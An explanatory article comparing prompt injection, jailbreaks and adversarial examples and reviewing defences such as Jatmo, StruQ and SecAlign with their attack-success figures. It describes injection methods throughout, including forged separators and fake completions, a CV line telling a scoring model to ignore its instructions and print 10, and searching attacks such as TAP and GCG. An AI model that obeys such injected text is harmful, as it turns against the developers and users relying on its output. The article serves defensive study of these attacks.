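# Which attacks on language models remain after a defence against prompt injection

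## What is the difference between prompt injection, a jailbreak and an adversarial example?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Companies build these models into other software. For example, a shop's website may use one to summarise customer reviews, and an employer may use one to score job applications. Much of this text comes from strangers, who can hide instructions in it. Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input data that makes the model follow the attacker's instruction instead of the developer's or the user's. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that ranks software security risks, put prompt injection first among the risks of language-model applications in August 2026, as it had in both earlier editions of the list, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026).

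In *Jatmo*, Piet, Alrashed and colleagues (2023) proposed defending against prompt injection by training a model for one job only, so that it never learns to follow instructions. They said that Jatmo does not aim to stop jailbreaks, which make a model break limits that its maker trained into it, or adversarial examples, which make a model answer wrongly although the right answer has not changed. All three attacks can arrive as text in the model's input and can look alike from outside, but each exploits a different part of the model's training.

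### What training puts into a model

The developer first trains the model to predict the next word in a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. The resulting base model can continue an article or a list of reviews convincingly, but nothing in this stage teaches it to treat a phrase like "summarise the following" as an instruction.

Instruction tuning trains a base model further, on a much smaller dataset than its original training data, to carry out instructions found in its input. The dataset consists of requests paired with good answers. Piet and colleagues name this stage as one of two causes of prompt injection, because a model that has learned to follow instructions may follow them wherever they appear, including in text the developer only meant it to process.

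Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for this: people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the main model is trained to give answers that the second model scores highly. In its taxonomy of attacks on AI, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes such methods as curbing tendencies that the base model already has. Attackers can try to elicit those tendencies despite the training.

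Prompt injection exploits instruction tuning, and a jailbreak defeats safety training. An adversarial example exploits errors in how the model interprets its input, so it doesn't depend on either kind of training. A model that learned its task from examples will make some of these errors.

### Prompt injection

An application typically sends the model one string made of two parts. Piet and colleagues write the call as $M(P + D)$, where $M$ is an ordinary instruction-tuned model, $P$ is the developer's prompt and $D$ is the data. The prompt is part of the application's source code and stays the same between calls, while the data changes every time and may come from anyone. Joining them creates the problem, because nothing then reliably marks where the trusted text ends.

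*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) traces this flaw back to payphones. The telephone network once signalled the end of a call with a 2600 Hz tone on the same line that carried the voices, and callers found that they could play the tone into the handset and call for free. SQL injection exploits the same flaw in databases. A visitor types part of a database command into a form field, and the database runs it. The lasting repair in both cases was to send commands and data separately. The StruQ defence applies this principle by training a model to take orders only from a separate prompt channel. Jatmo applies it by replacing $M(P + D)$ with $F(D)$, where $F$ is a model fine-tuned for the task in $P$ and given only the data.

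Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, supply a formal definition. They start from a target task, the job the user wants done, which consists of an instruction $s^t$ and data $x^t$. Without an attack the application returns $f(s^t \oplus x^t)$, where $f$ is the model and $\oplus$ joins two strings. This is $M(P + D)$ in other letters. The attacker has an injected task in mind, with its own instruction $s^e$ and its own data $x^e$, and uses some method $\mathcal{A}$ to build compromised data out of all the pieces:

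$$\tilde{x} = \mathcal{A}(x^t, s^e, x^e)$$

The application then computes $f(s^t \oplus \tilde{x})$ without detecting the change. By their definition, a prompt injection attack modifies the data $x^t$ so that the application accomplishes the injected task instead of the target task. The injected task can be anything, including the same kind of task as the target but with a different answer. Attacks differ only in $\mathcal{A}$, and the simplest concatenates the three strings.

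The definition does not specify what the attacker knows. A threat model is a description of who the attacker is, what the attacker can change or see, and what counts as success. In all three papers' threat models, the attacker can change the data but not the prompt. Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker also knows the prompt and the application's formatting, Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker does not, and Piet and colleagues make no assumption either way. A defence is more useful if it holds against the better-informed attacker.

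The definitions also differ slightly on what counts as success. For Chen and colleagues, an injection succeeds when the response obeys the hidden instruction, whether or not the model also does its proper task. The formal definition uses the words "instead of", which seems to exclude a response that does both. Piet and colleagues tested their models with instructions to print the word HACKED and counted a success only when the output contained nothing else. When they checked 3,900 attacked news summaries by hand, they found two in which the model printed the word and then wrote the summary. They counted neither as a success in the attack success rate, the share of attacked cases in which the attacker's goal is met, but Chen and colleagues' criterion would have counted both.

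They don't count mere sabotage either. If hostile text only stops the model from doing its job, the result is a denial of service, which an attacker who controls all the data could also cause by deleting it.

### Jailbreaks

Chen and colleagues distinguish jailbreaks from injections by the number of parties involved. A jailbreak involves two, the company that trained the model (the provider) and a hostile user. The provider has trained the model to observe limits, such as refusing to produce toxic text, and the user tries to get past them. An injection involves three parties: the provider, the developer who built an application on the model, and a hostile source of data. The provider and developer are both trustworthy, and the attacker chooses data that will defeat the developer's instructions in the prompt.

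Because the setting involves three parties, the injected instruction can be harmless in itself. Their example is an employer's application that asks a model to score CVs from 1 to 10. An applicant adds a line to the CV, perhaps in print too small for a person to notice, telling the model to ignore its instructions and print 10. The harm comes from how the employer uses the score. The number itself isn't toxic, so safety training would not make the model refuse, and a filter for harmful text would not catch it.

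A jailbreak succeeds when the model produces something that its maker trained it to withhold. A program can check whether an injected word appears in the output, but a jailbreak is harder to score because somebody has to judge whether the answer is harmful. NIST describes automated tests in which one model attacks another and a separate judge makes that decision. Nobody can jailbreak a base model under this definition, because it has had no safety training, though it may well write harmful text if the input leads that way.

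### Adversarial examples

In an adversarial example, the attacker changes an input so that the model gets it wrong, although a competent reader would give the same answer as before the change. The attacker gives no instructions and requests nothing the provider forbids, so this is neither a prompt injection nor a jailbreak. The model still tries to follow the developer's instruction but fails. The victim is whoever relies on the answer. Chen and colleagues describe these attacks only briefly, as ones that lower the model's performance.

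To judge whether such an attack succeeded, a tester needs to know the right answer. This is simple when the dataset has labels. Piet and colleagues tried their defence on seven tasks, including deciding whether a film review is positive and whether a comment is toxic, and the datasets for those two tasks come with labels. For a free-text summary, the tester has to decide what a fair summary would have been, which leaves more room for argument. The attack must also leave the right answer unchanged. If someone rewrites a complaint until it really is praise, the right answer has changed, and a model that classifies it as praise is correct.

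An adversarial example and a prompt injection can have the same goal. Liu and colleagues consider a spammer who wants a spam detector to label a social media post "non-spam". The spammer could inject an instruction into the post telling the model to give that answer, or create an adversarial example by rewording the advertisement until the model misclassifies it. The spammer's access, motive and outcome are the same either way, but stopping the model from following instructions would help only against the injection.

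### A review summariser, attacked four ways

Piet and colleagues illustrate prompt injection by simulating a feature on Amazon's product pages, a short AI-written summary of customer reviews. The same set-up is useful for comparing all the attacks. A shop's developer writes a prompt $P$ that asks for a one-paragraph summary of all the reviews of a product. The data $D$ is the reviews, and anyone with an account can add one. The shop shows the output, $M(P + D)$, to every visitor.

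A rival seller who posts a review containing an instruction to the model is carrying out a prompt injection. In the version by Piet and colleagues, the hostile review imitates the end of a finished summary, declares that the model's task has changed and demands a fixed output. They used a harmless word as the output, but remark that a competitor could just as well make the model say that the product is terrible and that all ten reviews are negative. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, the shop's request is $s^t$, the honest reviews are $x^t$, the instruction to print the false verdict is $s^e$ and the verdict itself is $x^e$. The attack succeeds if the verdict appears on the page. It deceives the shoppers, who are not among the three parties.

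Suppose the shop adds a box where shoppers can ask the same model questions, and one shopper asks for instructions for making a weapon, worded to get around the model's refusal. This is a jailbreak, and the reviews play no part in it. It is a two-party case, between the shopper and the model's provider, because the rule being broken is the provider's, even though the shop's developer is also present. The shopper succeeds if the model gives instructions it would normally refuse to give.

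The rival could instead take a favourable review and change words in it until the model counts it as a complaint. Any shopper or moderator checking for abuse would still read it as favourable. The review contains no order. The model is doing the task in $P$ but misreads one of its sources, which makes the review an adversarial example. One reworded review among hundreds might not change the summary, so a fair test has to check whether the summary is wrong, or at least whether the model misjudged that review.

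Finally, the rival posts an invented complaint in plain words. The model reads it correctly and reports that a customer complained. None of the three definitions covers this case, in which the summary is misleading because the review is a lie.

The same person submits the hidden order, the reworded praise and the invented complaint through the same form and for the same purpose, and the shop's database would show all three as reviews. Only the hidden order contains an instruction that the shop could look for. It is also the only one that would stop working if the shop replaced $M(P + D)$ with $F(D)$ and the new model had never learned to follow instructions.

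Attackers can also combine methods. A review might contain an instruction to print something that the model's safety training forbids. The attack works only if the model follows the instruction in the review and does not refuse the forbidden request. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* notes that injections can be used to jailbreak a model and that jailbreaking tactics can help an injection succeed, but it treats the two as distinct techniques.

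### The dispute over terms

Some writers draw these lines differently. In "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing", Willison (2024), who named prompt injection for its likeness to SQL injection, complains that people keep using the first term when they mean the second. He defines prompt injection as an attack on applications that works by joining untrusted input to a developer's trusted prompt, so an attack that doesn't join the two is not prompt injection. He defines jailbreaking as an attack on safety filters built into the model itself (both definitions are reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*).

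This has persuaded at least one specialist, Schulhoff (2024), who recalls in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking* having always thought of jailbreaking as the subset of injection in which the trick makes a model violate a company's terms of service. An exchange on X that included Willison changed Schulhoff's mind.

Piet and colleagues use a different test, based on where the broken rule was set. They call it prompt injection when a user talks a chatbot out of rules in the prompt or the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer puts before every conversation), but not when the provider imposed the rules through fine-tuning or RLHF. This usually agrees with Willison's test, since a rule in the prompt and a hostile message only reach the model together if someone has combined them.

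OWASP, by contrast, says in its 2025 list that "Jailbreaking is a form of prompt injection" in which the attacker's input makes the model disregard its safety protocols entirely (quoted in FireTail's *Prompt Injection*, 2025). According to the Japanese edition of the same entry, *LLM01:2025 プロンプトインジェクション (Prompt Injection)*, developers can reduce injection with safeguards in system prompts and input handling, but effective prevention of jailbreaks takes continual updates to the model's training and safety mechanisms. These remedies seem to me too different for the two attacks to share one heading.

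According to a summary by Respan (2026), a company that sells testing tools, the 2026 edition defines injection even more broadly, as any input that alters the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. Read literally, this definition includes the rival's reworded praise, which contains no instruction. OWASP probably does not mean it literally, since the same summary separates weaknesses in document search from injection because they do not exploit instruction-following.

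NIST classifies attacks mainly by who supplies the malicious input. An attack that the system's primary user makes through its input is a direct prompting attack. A jailbreak is a direct prompting attack that aims to get around restrictions on the model's output. Direct prompt injection is a direct prompting attack in which the user's instructions come after more trusted ones, such as a system prompt. Indirect prompt injection comes from a third party who controls a document or web page that the model will read, and the primary user is often the victim. NIST does not apply this scheme consistently, because it also lists jailbreaking among the techniques of indirect injection, where the attacker is by definition someone other than the user.

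A customer-service chatbot, an example from Piet and colleagues, changes class depending on whose definition applies. Say the shop runs one, and a user gets it to write a toxic comment. In one version the rule against such comments stands in the shop's system prompt. In the other the system prompt does not mention the matter, and the provider trained the rule into the model. The user types the same message both times. Applying each definition to the two versions gives these results:

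| Definition | Rule in the system prompt | Rule trained into the model |
|---|---|---|
| Piet and colleagues | Prompt injection | Jailbreak only |
| Chen and colleagues | Prompt injection, as the rule is the developer's | Jailbreak only, as the rule is the provider's |
| Willison | Prompt injection | Jailbreak only |
| OWASP, 2025 list | Prompt injection | Jailbreak, and therefore prompt injection |
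| NIST | Jailbreak and direct prompt injection | Jailbreak, and direct prompt injection too, as a system prompt is present |

NIST's first entry follows from its account of restrictions, which counts system prompts and RLHF alike as defences that a jailbreak can circumvent.

Under the narrower definitions, a company could reduce its count of successful injections by moving a rule from the prompt into training, without preventing a single toxic comment. The broader OWASP definition avoids this problem, but a developer who learned the term from the 2025 list could read that a single-task model resists prompt injection and reasonably conclude that it also resists jailbreaks. Piet and colleagues expressly do not claim this.

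## How do defences against prompt injection work, and what do their authors leave out?

Without retraining a model, a developer can filter the data for suspicious phrases or add a warning to the prompt. Piet and colleagues explain that filters fail because an attacker can translate or encode the instruction, and no list of phrases covers every variant. Warnings help somewhat. Chen and colleagues tried several on Llama-7B, a small open model, against an injection that worked 96% of the time without a defence. Telling the model in the prompt to ignore any commands in the data lowered the rate only to 83%. Repeating the original task after the data lowered it to 39%, which is still far too high for software that constantly reads text from strangers.

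Jatmo and the defences that followed it change the model. Jatmo builds a model that never learned to follow instructions. StruQ, SecAlign and Meta SecAlign train the model to follow instructions only from a trusted source.

### How Jatmo builds a single-task model

The name is short for "Jack of all trades, master of one". The developer starts with a task prompt $P$, an ordinary instruction-tuned model $M$ to act as teacher, and a base model $B$. The developer would apply the method to the shop's review summariser as follows.

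The shop collects a few hundred sets of past reviews, $D_1, D_2, \dots$ It sends each set to the teacher with the prompt and stores the answer, $R_i = M(P + D_i)$. The teacher is itself open to prompt injection, but Piet and colleagues consider this step safe because the teacher sees only harmless inputs that no attacker controls. If the dataset already includes correct answers, the shop can use those instead. The shop then fine-tunes $B$ on the pairs $(D_i, R_i)$ to get a model $F$ that summarises reviews.

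Those pairs do not include the prompt. $F$ learns the task from reviews followed by summaries, and in use the shop sends it only the reviews, so $F(D)$ replaces $M(P + D)$. This removes both causes to which Piet and colleagues attribute prompt injection. The developer's instruction no longer shares a channel with strangers' reviews, and the model that reads the reviews has had no instruction tuning. $F$ should therefore process an order hidden in a review as part of the text to summarise.

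The argument depends on starting from a base model. Piet and colleagues expect the same fine-tuning to fail on an instruction-tuned model, because it would already be able to interpret many tasks. AI companies were increasingly offering only instruction-tuned models, so Piet and colleagues urged them to keep letting customers fine-tune base models.

Even with a base model, the argument is plausible but unproven. Base models learn from internet text, which is full of requests followed by replies, so they may have picked up some tendency to comply. Fine-tuning also doesn't erase the base model's tendencies. Piet and colleagues found that their translation model was unstable when they sampled its words more randomly, and suspected that it was switching between its new task and simply continuing the text, as the base model did. *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks*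 (2025) describes an attempt to rebuild Jatmo on two open base models and retest it.

Jatmo requires a separate model for every prompt an application uses, so it cannot be used for a chatbot, where each prompt occurs once. However, the finished model runs at least as fast as an undefended one, and because it performs only one task, it can often be smaller and cheaper.

### Training without real examples

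A new application may have no past inputs to learn from, so Piet and colleagues also let a model generate them. GPT-4 first writes ten sample inputs, called seeds. It then writes hundreds more, each time using one randomly chosen seed as a guide, which keeps the inputs similar in structure but varied in content. Finally, it rewrites them all into one format, because some generated sets of reviews, for example, have star ratings and others don't. The teacher then answers these inputs as before.

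Piet and colleagues tested this on translation and the three summarising tasks, with up to 800 invented inputs for training. When they gave GPT-4 one real example to imitate, the trained models reached 96% of the teacher's quality on real data, compared with 98% for models trained on 400 real inputs. Without a real example, the method still worked for reviews and translation, but the news model did worse because it had been fitted to GPT-4's invented articles, which differed from real ones in length, style and layout. The invented inputs were also less varied than real ones, so a model needed about twice as many to perform equally well.

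With real data, ten examples were enough for the review summariser to match the teacher, and a hundred were enough for the news summariser.

### What the Jatmo test measured

The main test covered seven tasks: summarising code, product reviews and news articles, translating English into French, and judging the sentiment of film reviews, the toxicity of comments and the similarity of two sentences. The teacher was GPT-3.5-Turbo, and the base model was OpenAI's davinci-002. No task took more than 400 training examples.

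Piet and colleagues attacked each model with 13 injections. Ten were the attacks that worked best on GPT-3.5-Turbo in HackAPrompt, a collection from a public competition. They wrote the other three by hand for the specific task, keeping the most effective of several attempts. They placed each injection at the start of the input, at the end and at a random point in the middle, which made 39 attacked versions of each test input.

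For each task and position, they reported the success rate of the best injection. Against GPT-3.5-Turbo, this rate averaged 87%, with about 97% at either end of the input and 67% in the middle. Against the Jatmo models, it averaged below 0.5%. The rate was 2% for injections at the end of the product reviews, 1% for injections at the start of the news articles, and zero for every other combination of task and position. The injection that succeeded on the reviews was considerably longer than the reviews.

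They also give the result as two successes in 23,400 attacked inputs. That sounds more impressive than 0.5%, but it averages over all the injections, including the weak ones, and a real attacker would use the best one. The count also doesn't quite fit the other figures. At 3,900 attacked inputs per task, 23,400 covers six tasks rather than seven, and two successes would explain the 2% on reviews but not the 1% on news. Whichever figure is right, the drop from 87% is very large.

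The models lost little quality, scoring within 2% of GPT-3.5-Turbo on every task. Scores on the three judging tasks measure accuracy against human labels. On the other four tasks, GPT-3.5-Turbo rated the answers from 0 to 100, although it was also the teacher model and the baseline for comparison.

However, the test counted an attack as successful only if the model printed a fixed string, usually HACKED, and nothing else. A sentiment model that has been shown only "positive" and "negative" as answers is unlikely to print HACKED for any reason, so a score of zero on that task is weak evidence that the defence works. A film studio attacking the same model would want it to print "positive", which it routinely does anyway. None of the injections asked for an ordinary wrong answer like this. If one had and the model had given that answer, the cause would have been unclear, because the model might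 have obeyed the order or simply been influenced by the word "positive" in it.

The attacks were also static, drawn from a fixed list compiled without regard to the defence under test. The ten competition entries were picked for their effect on GPT-3.5-Turbo, an instruction-following model, and Piet and colleagues describe no attempt to revise an injection after seeing how a Jatmo model responded. They acknowledge that more sophisticated attacks might exist and invite others to look for them.

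### StruQ: one model, two channels

Sizhe Chen, one of the Jatmo team, went on to lead the work on StruQ and each of its successors. Jatmo needs a new model for every task, while StruQ hardens a single model that can do any task. That model still has to read instructions, so the defence must teach it which ones to follow. Chen and colleagues do this with a front-end, which is ordinary software placed in front of the model, and a modified form of instruction tuning.

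The front-end is meant to stop attackers from forging the marker between the prompt and the data. Applications usually use a line of ordinary characters as this marker, and an attacker can type the same line. The attacker can then put a fake answer to the developer's prompt in the data, followed by what looks like a new prompt. Chen and colleagues call this a completion attack, and it fooled the undefended Llama model 96% of the time.

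StruQ replaces the typed markers with reserved tokens. A token is one of the short pieces into which a model divides text, and StruQ's reserved tokens are used only to separate the prompt from the data. The front-end deletes anything in the data that would become a reserved token. It repeats this until the text stops changing, because deleting one marker may join the halves of another.

Training then teaches the model what the separation means. The starting point is a standard instruction-tuning dataset, in which each example has a prompt $p_j$, some data $d_j$ and a good response $r_j$. Chen and colleagues leave half of the examples alone, to preserve the model's general ability. Into the data of another quarter they insert the prompt and data of some other example, while leaving the target response as it was:

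$$(p_j,\; d_j \,\|\, p_i \,\|\, d_i,\; r_j)$$

Here $\|$ joins two pieces of text. The model receives two instructions, $p_j$ in the right place and $p_i$ in the wrong one, and is trained to answer only $p_j$. The last quarter of the examples imitate completion attacks, with made-up markers and a fake response before the misplaced instruction. Examples without a data part always stay unchanged.

The misplaced instructions are harmless and deliberately come from the same dataset as the real ones, so the model has only their position to distinguish them by. If they sounded hostile, the model could learn to ignore hostile-sounding text and still obey an injection that sounded harmless. Chen and colleagues suspect that BIPIA, a similar defence, had this problem because its training injections came from a different source than its prompts. On their test inputs, a simple attack that tells the model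 to ignore its earlier instructions succeeded against BIPIA 54% of the time and never against StruQ.

The StruQ team trained versions of Llama-7B and Mistral-7B with its defence, then attacked them by adding an instruction to print "Hacked!" to the end of each of 208 test inputs. No attack written by hand succeeded more than 2% of the time. These included attacks that the team designed with knowledge of its own defence, using markers slightly different from the real ones to try to fool the model. On a standard comparison of answer quality, the Llama model did as well as before and the Mistral model lost about one percentage point.

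Attacks that search for a good injection did much better. In one, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), a second language model writes an injection and revises it based on the target's response, repeating this about a hundred times. TAP succeeded 9% of the time against the StruQ version of Llama and 36% against the StruQ version of Mistral, down from 97% and 100% without the defence. The other, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses the model's internal calculations to find a string of characters that makes the attacker's desired output more likely, so the attacker needs a copy of the model. GCG still succeeded 58% of the time against Llama and 56% against Mistral with the defence in place.

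Both attacks are adaptive, meaning that the attacker revises them using knowledge of the defence or feedback from it. Jatmo was not tested against adaptive attacks, so its 0.5% attack success rate is not evidence that it is safer than StruQ. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that StruQ is not fully secure. They say these attacks succeed because the injections are tailored to the developer's prompt, while StruQ was trained only on generic ones. For example, when the request was for directions to Hollywood, one TAP injection had the model announce its arrival with the forbidden word.

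### Is this a prepared statement for language models?

Both designs adapt a database technique, the prepared statement (or parameterised query), which protects against SQL injection. The program sends the database a template with a gap in it, such as "find the customer whose name is ___", and separately sends whatever the visitor typed as the value for the gap. Only the template determines what the database does, so if a visitor types a command into the name field, the database searches for a customer whose name is that text instead of running the command.

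Piet and colleagues say that this inspired Jatmo. They argue that most applications don't need to mix instructions and data in one string, because the developer's prompt never changes. The prompt can therefore serve as the template, and the data can fill the gap. Chen and colleagues similarly call the usual way of calling a model unsafe by design, and their own two-part query safe by design.

In December 2025, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing the two is dangerous because it leads security engineers to expect a complete fix. A database treats commands and values differently. A language model only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, and any distinction it makes between instructions and data comes from training. He prefers to think of the model as a "confused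 deputy", a program that can be tricked into using its powers for someone who lacks them. He regards language models as inherently confusable, unlike ordinary confused deputies, which can be fixed. He advises limiting the damage with conventional code, so that a model reading a stranger's email, for instance, has only the powers one would give the stranger.

StruQ supports his view. Its front-end does offer a guarantee like a database's, because no data can contain a reserved token. But the model then receives the prompt and the data as one sequence, and whether it ignores an instruction in the data depends on how well the training worked. StruQ failed against GCG more than half the time.

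Jatmo comes closer to a prepared statement, because the developer's prompt isn't in the input for an attacker to override. But while a value in a database query cannot change which operation the database performs, every word of $D$ affects what $F$ writes next, and only fine-tuning keeps $F$ to its task.

### SecAlign: teaching the model what to avoid

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, trace StruQ's weakness to its training objective. For an attacked input $x$, StruQ raises the probability of the desirable response $y_w$, the one that answers the developer's prompt. It minimises

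$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{StruQ}} = -\log p(y_w \mid x)$$

and does nothing directly about the undesirable response $y_l$, which answers the injection. In a classifier with two labels this would hardly matter, because making one label likelier makes the other less likely. But a language model with a vocabulary of $V$ tokens can write $V^L$ different responses of length $L$. Raising the probability of one of them may leave a particular other one almost where it was.

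SecAlign therefore trains on both responses. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks for a Python function and the data describes the task, which is to determine whether a number is prime. SecAlign adds a question from another example in the dataset, "Do dinosaurs exist?", to the end of the data as the injection. The desirable response is the Python function, and the undesirable one is that dinosaurs are extinct. Both are already in the dataset as correct answers to their own questions, so nobody has to write them.

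Training on such pairs is called preference optimisation, and companies commonly use it to fit models to human preferences about, say, offensive language. There, people must judge which response is better. Here the rule is simple enough for a program to build the whole dataset by joining strings. SecAlign uses a standard method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which starts by measuring how much likelier training has made a response $y$:

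$$g(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before the training began. SecAlign then minimises a loss that compares this gain for the two responses:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$, set to 0.1, controls how strongly the formula discourages the model from diverging from the copy. The loss falls as the desirable response becomes more likely relative to the undesirable one. In tests on Llama-7B, StruQ lowered the average log probability of the undesirable response to about −140 and SecAlign lowered it to about −300, while the desirable response stayed as likely as before.

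Chen and colleagues applied StruQ and SecAlign to two instruction-tuned models and ran three attacks that search for an injection, including GCG. The most successful of the three worked 89% of the time against the undefended Mistral-7B-Instruct, 27% with StruQ and 1% with SecAlign. For Llama3-8B-Instruct the figures were 97%, 45% and 8%. Handwritten attacks never succeeded against SecAlign. *Defending against prompt injection with structured queries (StruQ) and preference optimization (SecAlign)* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2025), a plain-language account of the work, reports that searching attacks succeeded less than 15% of the time on all five models tested.

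Those tests put the injection at the end of the data, where SecAlign had seen it in training. On a larger benchmark with a different injected task in each of its 9,100 inputs, a simple attack on SecAlign succeeded 6.5% of the time with the injection at the end and 11% with it at the start. StruQ kept the rate to 2.1% or less in every position, partly because its training had made the model worse at answering in general. On inputs without an injection, a judge preferred StruQ's answers to the undefended model's only 19% of the time, compared with 47% for SecAlign, where 50% would mean equal quality.

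Data can legitimately contain instructions. A user may ask for a clearer version of a sentence that happens to be a command, and the model should rewrite the command without obeying or skipping it. In 50 such cases that Chen and colleagues checked by hand, the undefended Llama3-8B-Instruct did this 16% of the time. The SecAlign version did clearly better, at 52%, but still failed in nearly half of the cases.

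### Meta SecAlign: the same idea in a large model

The models in these experiments were small. In *Meta SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Meta's Llama 3 series and publicly released versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Chat models already label each message by its role. The system message holds the developer's standing instructions, the user message holds the request, and the assistant message holds the reply. Meta SecAlign adds an "input" role for untrusted text. To protect an application, a developer changes one line of code to put retrieved documents or web pages into an input message.

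The team also changed the training data by placing the injection at random before or after the genuine data, so that the model can't learn to just ignore the last sentence. They also replaced older answers from a weaker model with desirable and undesirable responses written by the undefended model, so that training changes which instruction the model follows but not its style.

These changes had little effect on security but made the defended model much more useful. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks for AI agents that call software tools, the undefended 70-billion-parameter model completed 57% of the tasks. The model defended with the original SecAlign data completed only 6%, though it would still have had an excellent security score. With either change alone it completed about 16%, and with both it completed 77%.

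The 19,157 training examples were all general questions and answers, with no agent tasks, but the protection carried over to agents. The rate of successful injections fell from 54% to 0.5% on InjecAgent, where the attacker tries to trigger a malicious tool call, and from 14% to 2% on AgentDojo. On both benchmarks, Chen and colleagues also repeated the user's request after the retrieved data, for both defended and undefended models, and this additional defence lowered the rates for almost all of them. They found that more capable Llama models were easier to inject when undefended, presumably because they follow instructions better, but that training brought all of them to a similar level of security.

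Like Jatmo's original test, though, this one used no attack that searches for an injection. Chen and colleagues suspected that such attacks would do substantially better, and later ones had success rates above 95%.

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, blame this partly on the frozen copy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in the formula above. The copy holds the new model close to the old one's behaviour on attacked inputs, which is the behaviour that needs to change. SecPO keeps the formula but measures the change against the old model's behaviour on the same input with the injection removed. It also trains on much stronger injections, which another model refined through repeated attempts.

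### What the authors exclude

Each team states what its defence is not meant to do.

| Defence | Trusted text | Attacks that its authors exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Jatmo | The developer's prompt, used only to create training data | Jailbreaks, adversarial examples |
| StruQ | The prompt | Jailbreaks, data extraction, other attacks on language models |
| SecAlign | The prompt | All attacks other than prompt injection, for example jailbreaks and data extraction |
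| Meta SecAlign | System and user messages | Jailbreaks, direct prompt injection, data extraction |
| SecPO | System and user messages | All attacks by a malicious user, including jailbreaks and direct prompt injection |

Data extraction means getting a model to reveal text it was trained on. Only Jatmo lists adversarial examples among its exclusions, but the exclusions in StruQ and SecAlign are worded broadly enough to cover them.

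The papers differ on whether their defences cover direct prompt injection, in which the user is the attacker. Piet and colleagues consider Jatmo applicable to it, while Meta SecAlign and SecPO exclude it. They differ because a Jatmo model treats everything it receives as data, including what the user types, whereas Meta SecAlign trains the model to follow instructions in the user's message, which is where a hostile user's instructions arrive. A developer could put the user's text into the input role instead, but a chatbot that ignored all its users' instructions would be of little use.

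Jatmo also doesn't count denial of service as a successful attack, because the attacker could simply delete the data. That is fair when one person supplies the whole input, such as a CV, but not for the review summariser, where a rival controls one review and can't delete the other nine. If the rival's review turned the summary into nonsense, the shop would lose a summary that the rival had no other way to remove. Among the 3,900 attacked news articles, Piet and colleagues found two for which the Jatmo model produced nonsense containing the word HACKED, and scored both as failed attacks. The later tests also don't count denial of service where they check only whether a response begins with "Hacked".

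Behind all these exclusions is a shared idea of what a perfect defence would do. Chen and colleagues write it down for SecPO as a requirement on an ideal model:

$$\pi_{\text{ideal}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{injected}}) = \pi_{\text{undefended}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{clean}})$$

When an input contains an injection, the ideal model responds exactly as the undefended model would have if nobody had tampered with the data. This requirement covers whose instruction the model follows. It doesn't cover whether the response is harmless or correct, because the response only has to match what the undefended model would have written.

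When the data contains no injection, the two sides of the equation describe the same input, so the ideal model gives the same answer as the undefended model. If a user words a dangerous request so that it gets past the undefended model's safety training, the ideal model gives the same dangerous answer. The ideal model also wrongly treats the rival's reworded praise as a complaint, as the undefended model does, because the praise contains no injection.

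Jatmo applies the same standard in another form, since its training target is the teacher model's answer, $R_i = M(P + D_i)$, whether or not that answer is correct. Three of the seven test datasets had human labels, but Piet and colleagues still trained on the teacher's answers to avoid giving their models an unfair advantage over GPT-3.5-Turbo. A Jatmo model that matched its teacher perfectly on clean inputs would resist every injected instruction but still misclassify every film review that the teacher misclassified.

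## Do injected instructions still get through a hardened model?

The Jatmo team tested its models against a fixed list of injections and invited others to look for more effective ones. The only direct retest found so far is *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* (Omar Suri and John McCrae, December 2025). Injections got through all three of the Jatmo-style models that Suri and McCrae built, though far less often than through an ordinary instruction-tuned model.

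### The Jatmo retest

Suri and McCrae chose a task much like the shop's review summariser. They put Amazon reviews of beauty products into groups of three and had GPT-3.5 summarise each group, which gave them 1,500 training pairs. They fine-tuned three open base models on these pairs: Meta's Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen1.5 (4 billion and 0.5 billion). For comparison, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo, which was already instruction-tuned.

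They generated the attacks with a modified version of HouYi, a program that builds an injection by joining ordinary input, a separator and the attacker's instruction. The instruction was either to add the word "pwned" to the end of the answer or to give the current date. They used ChatGPT to reword each instruction in many ways and combined the rewordings with different separators and inputs. They tested each model with 72 injections for each instruction.

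| Model | Added the word | Gave a date | Average | Overlap with reference summaries (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5, 0.5 billion | 13.8% | 5.6% | 9.7% | 0.29 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 16.7% | 5.6% | 11.1% | 0.33 |
| Qwen1.5, 4 billion | 26.4% | 23.6% | 25.0% | 0.43 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.88 |

The last row supports the Jatmo team's prediction that fine-tuning on one task would not protect a model that could already follow instructions. But the rates in the other rows are far above the 0.5% in the original test. Scoring may explain part of the gap. Suri and McCrae counted any answer that ended with the attacker's word as hijacked, even if it came after a proper summary, which the Jatmo team would not have done. Suri and McCrae's date test was looser still. It accepted anything that looked like a date or a phrase such as "current date", so a model that only copied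 those words from the injection into its summary would have counted as hijacked.

The averages also understate what a patient attacker could do. For each goal, at least four of the 72 injections worked on every model, so an attacker who tried them all would have succeeded.

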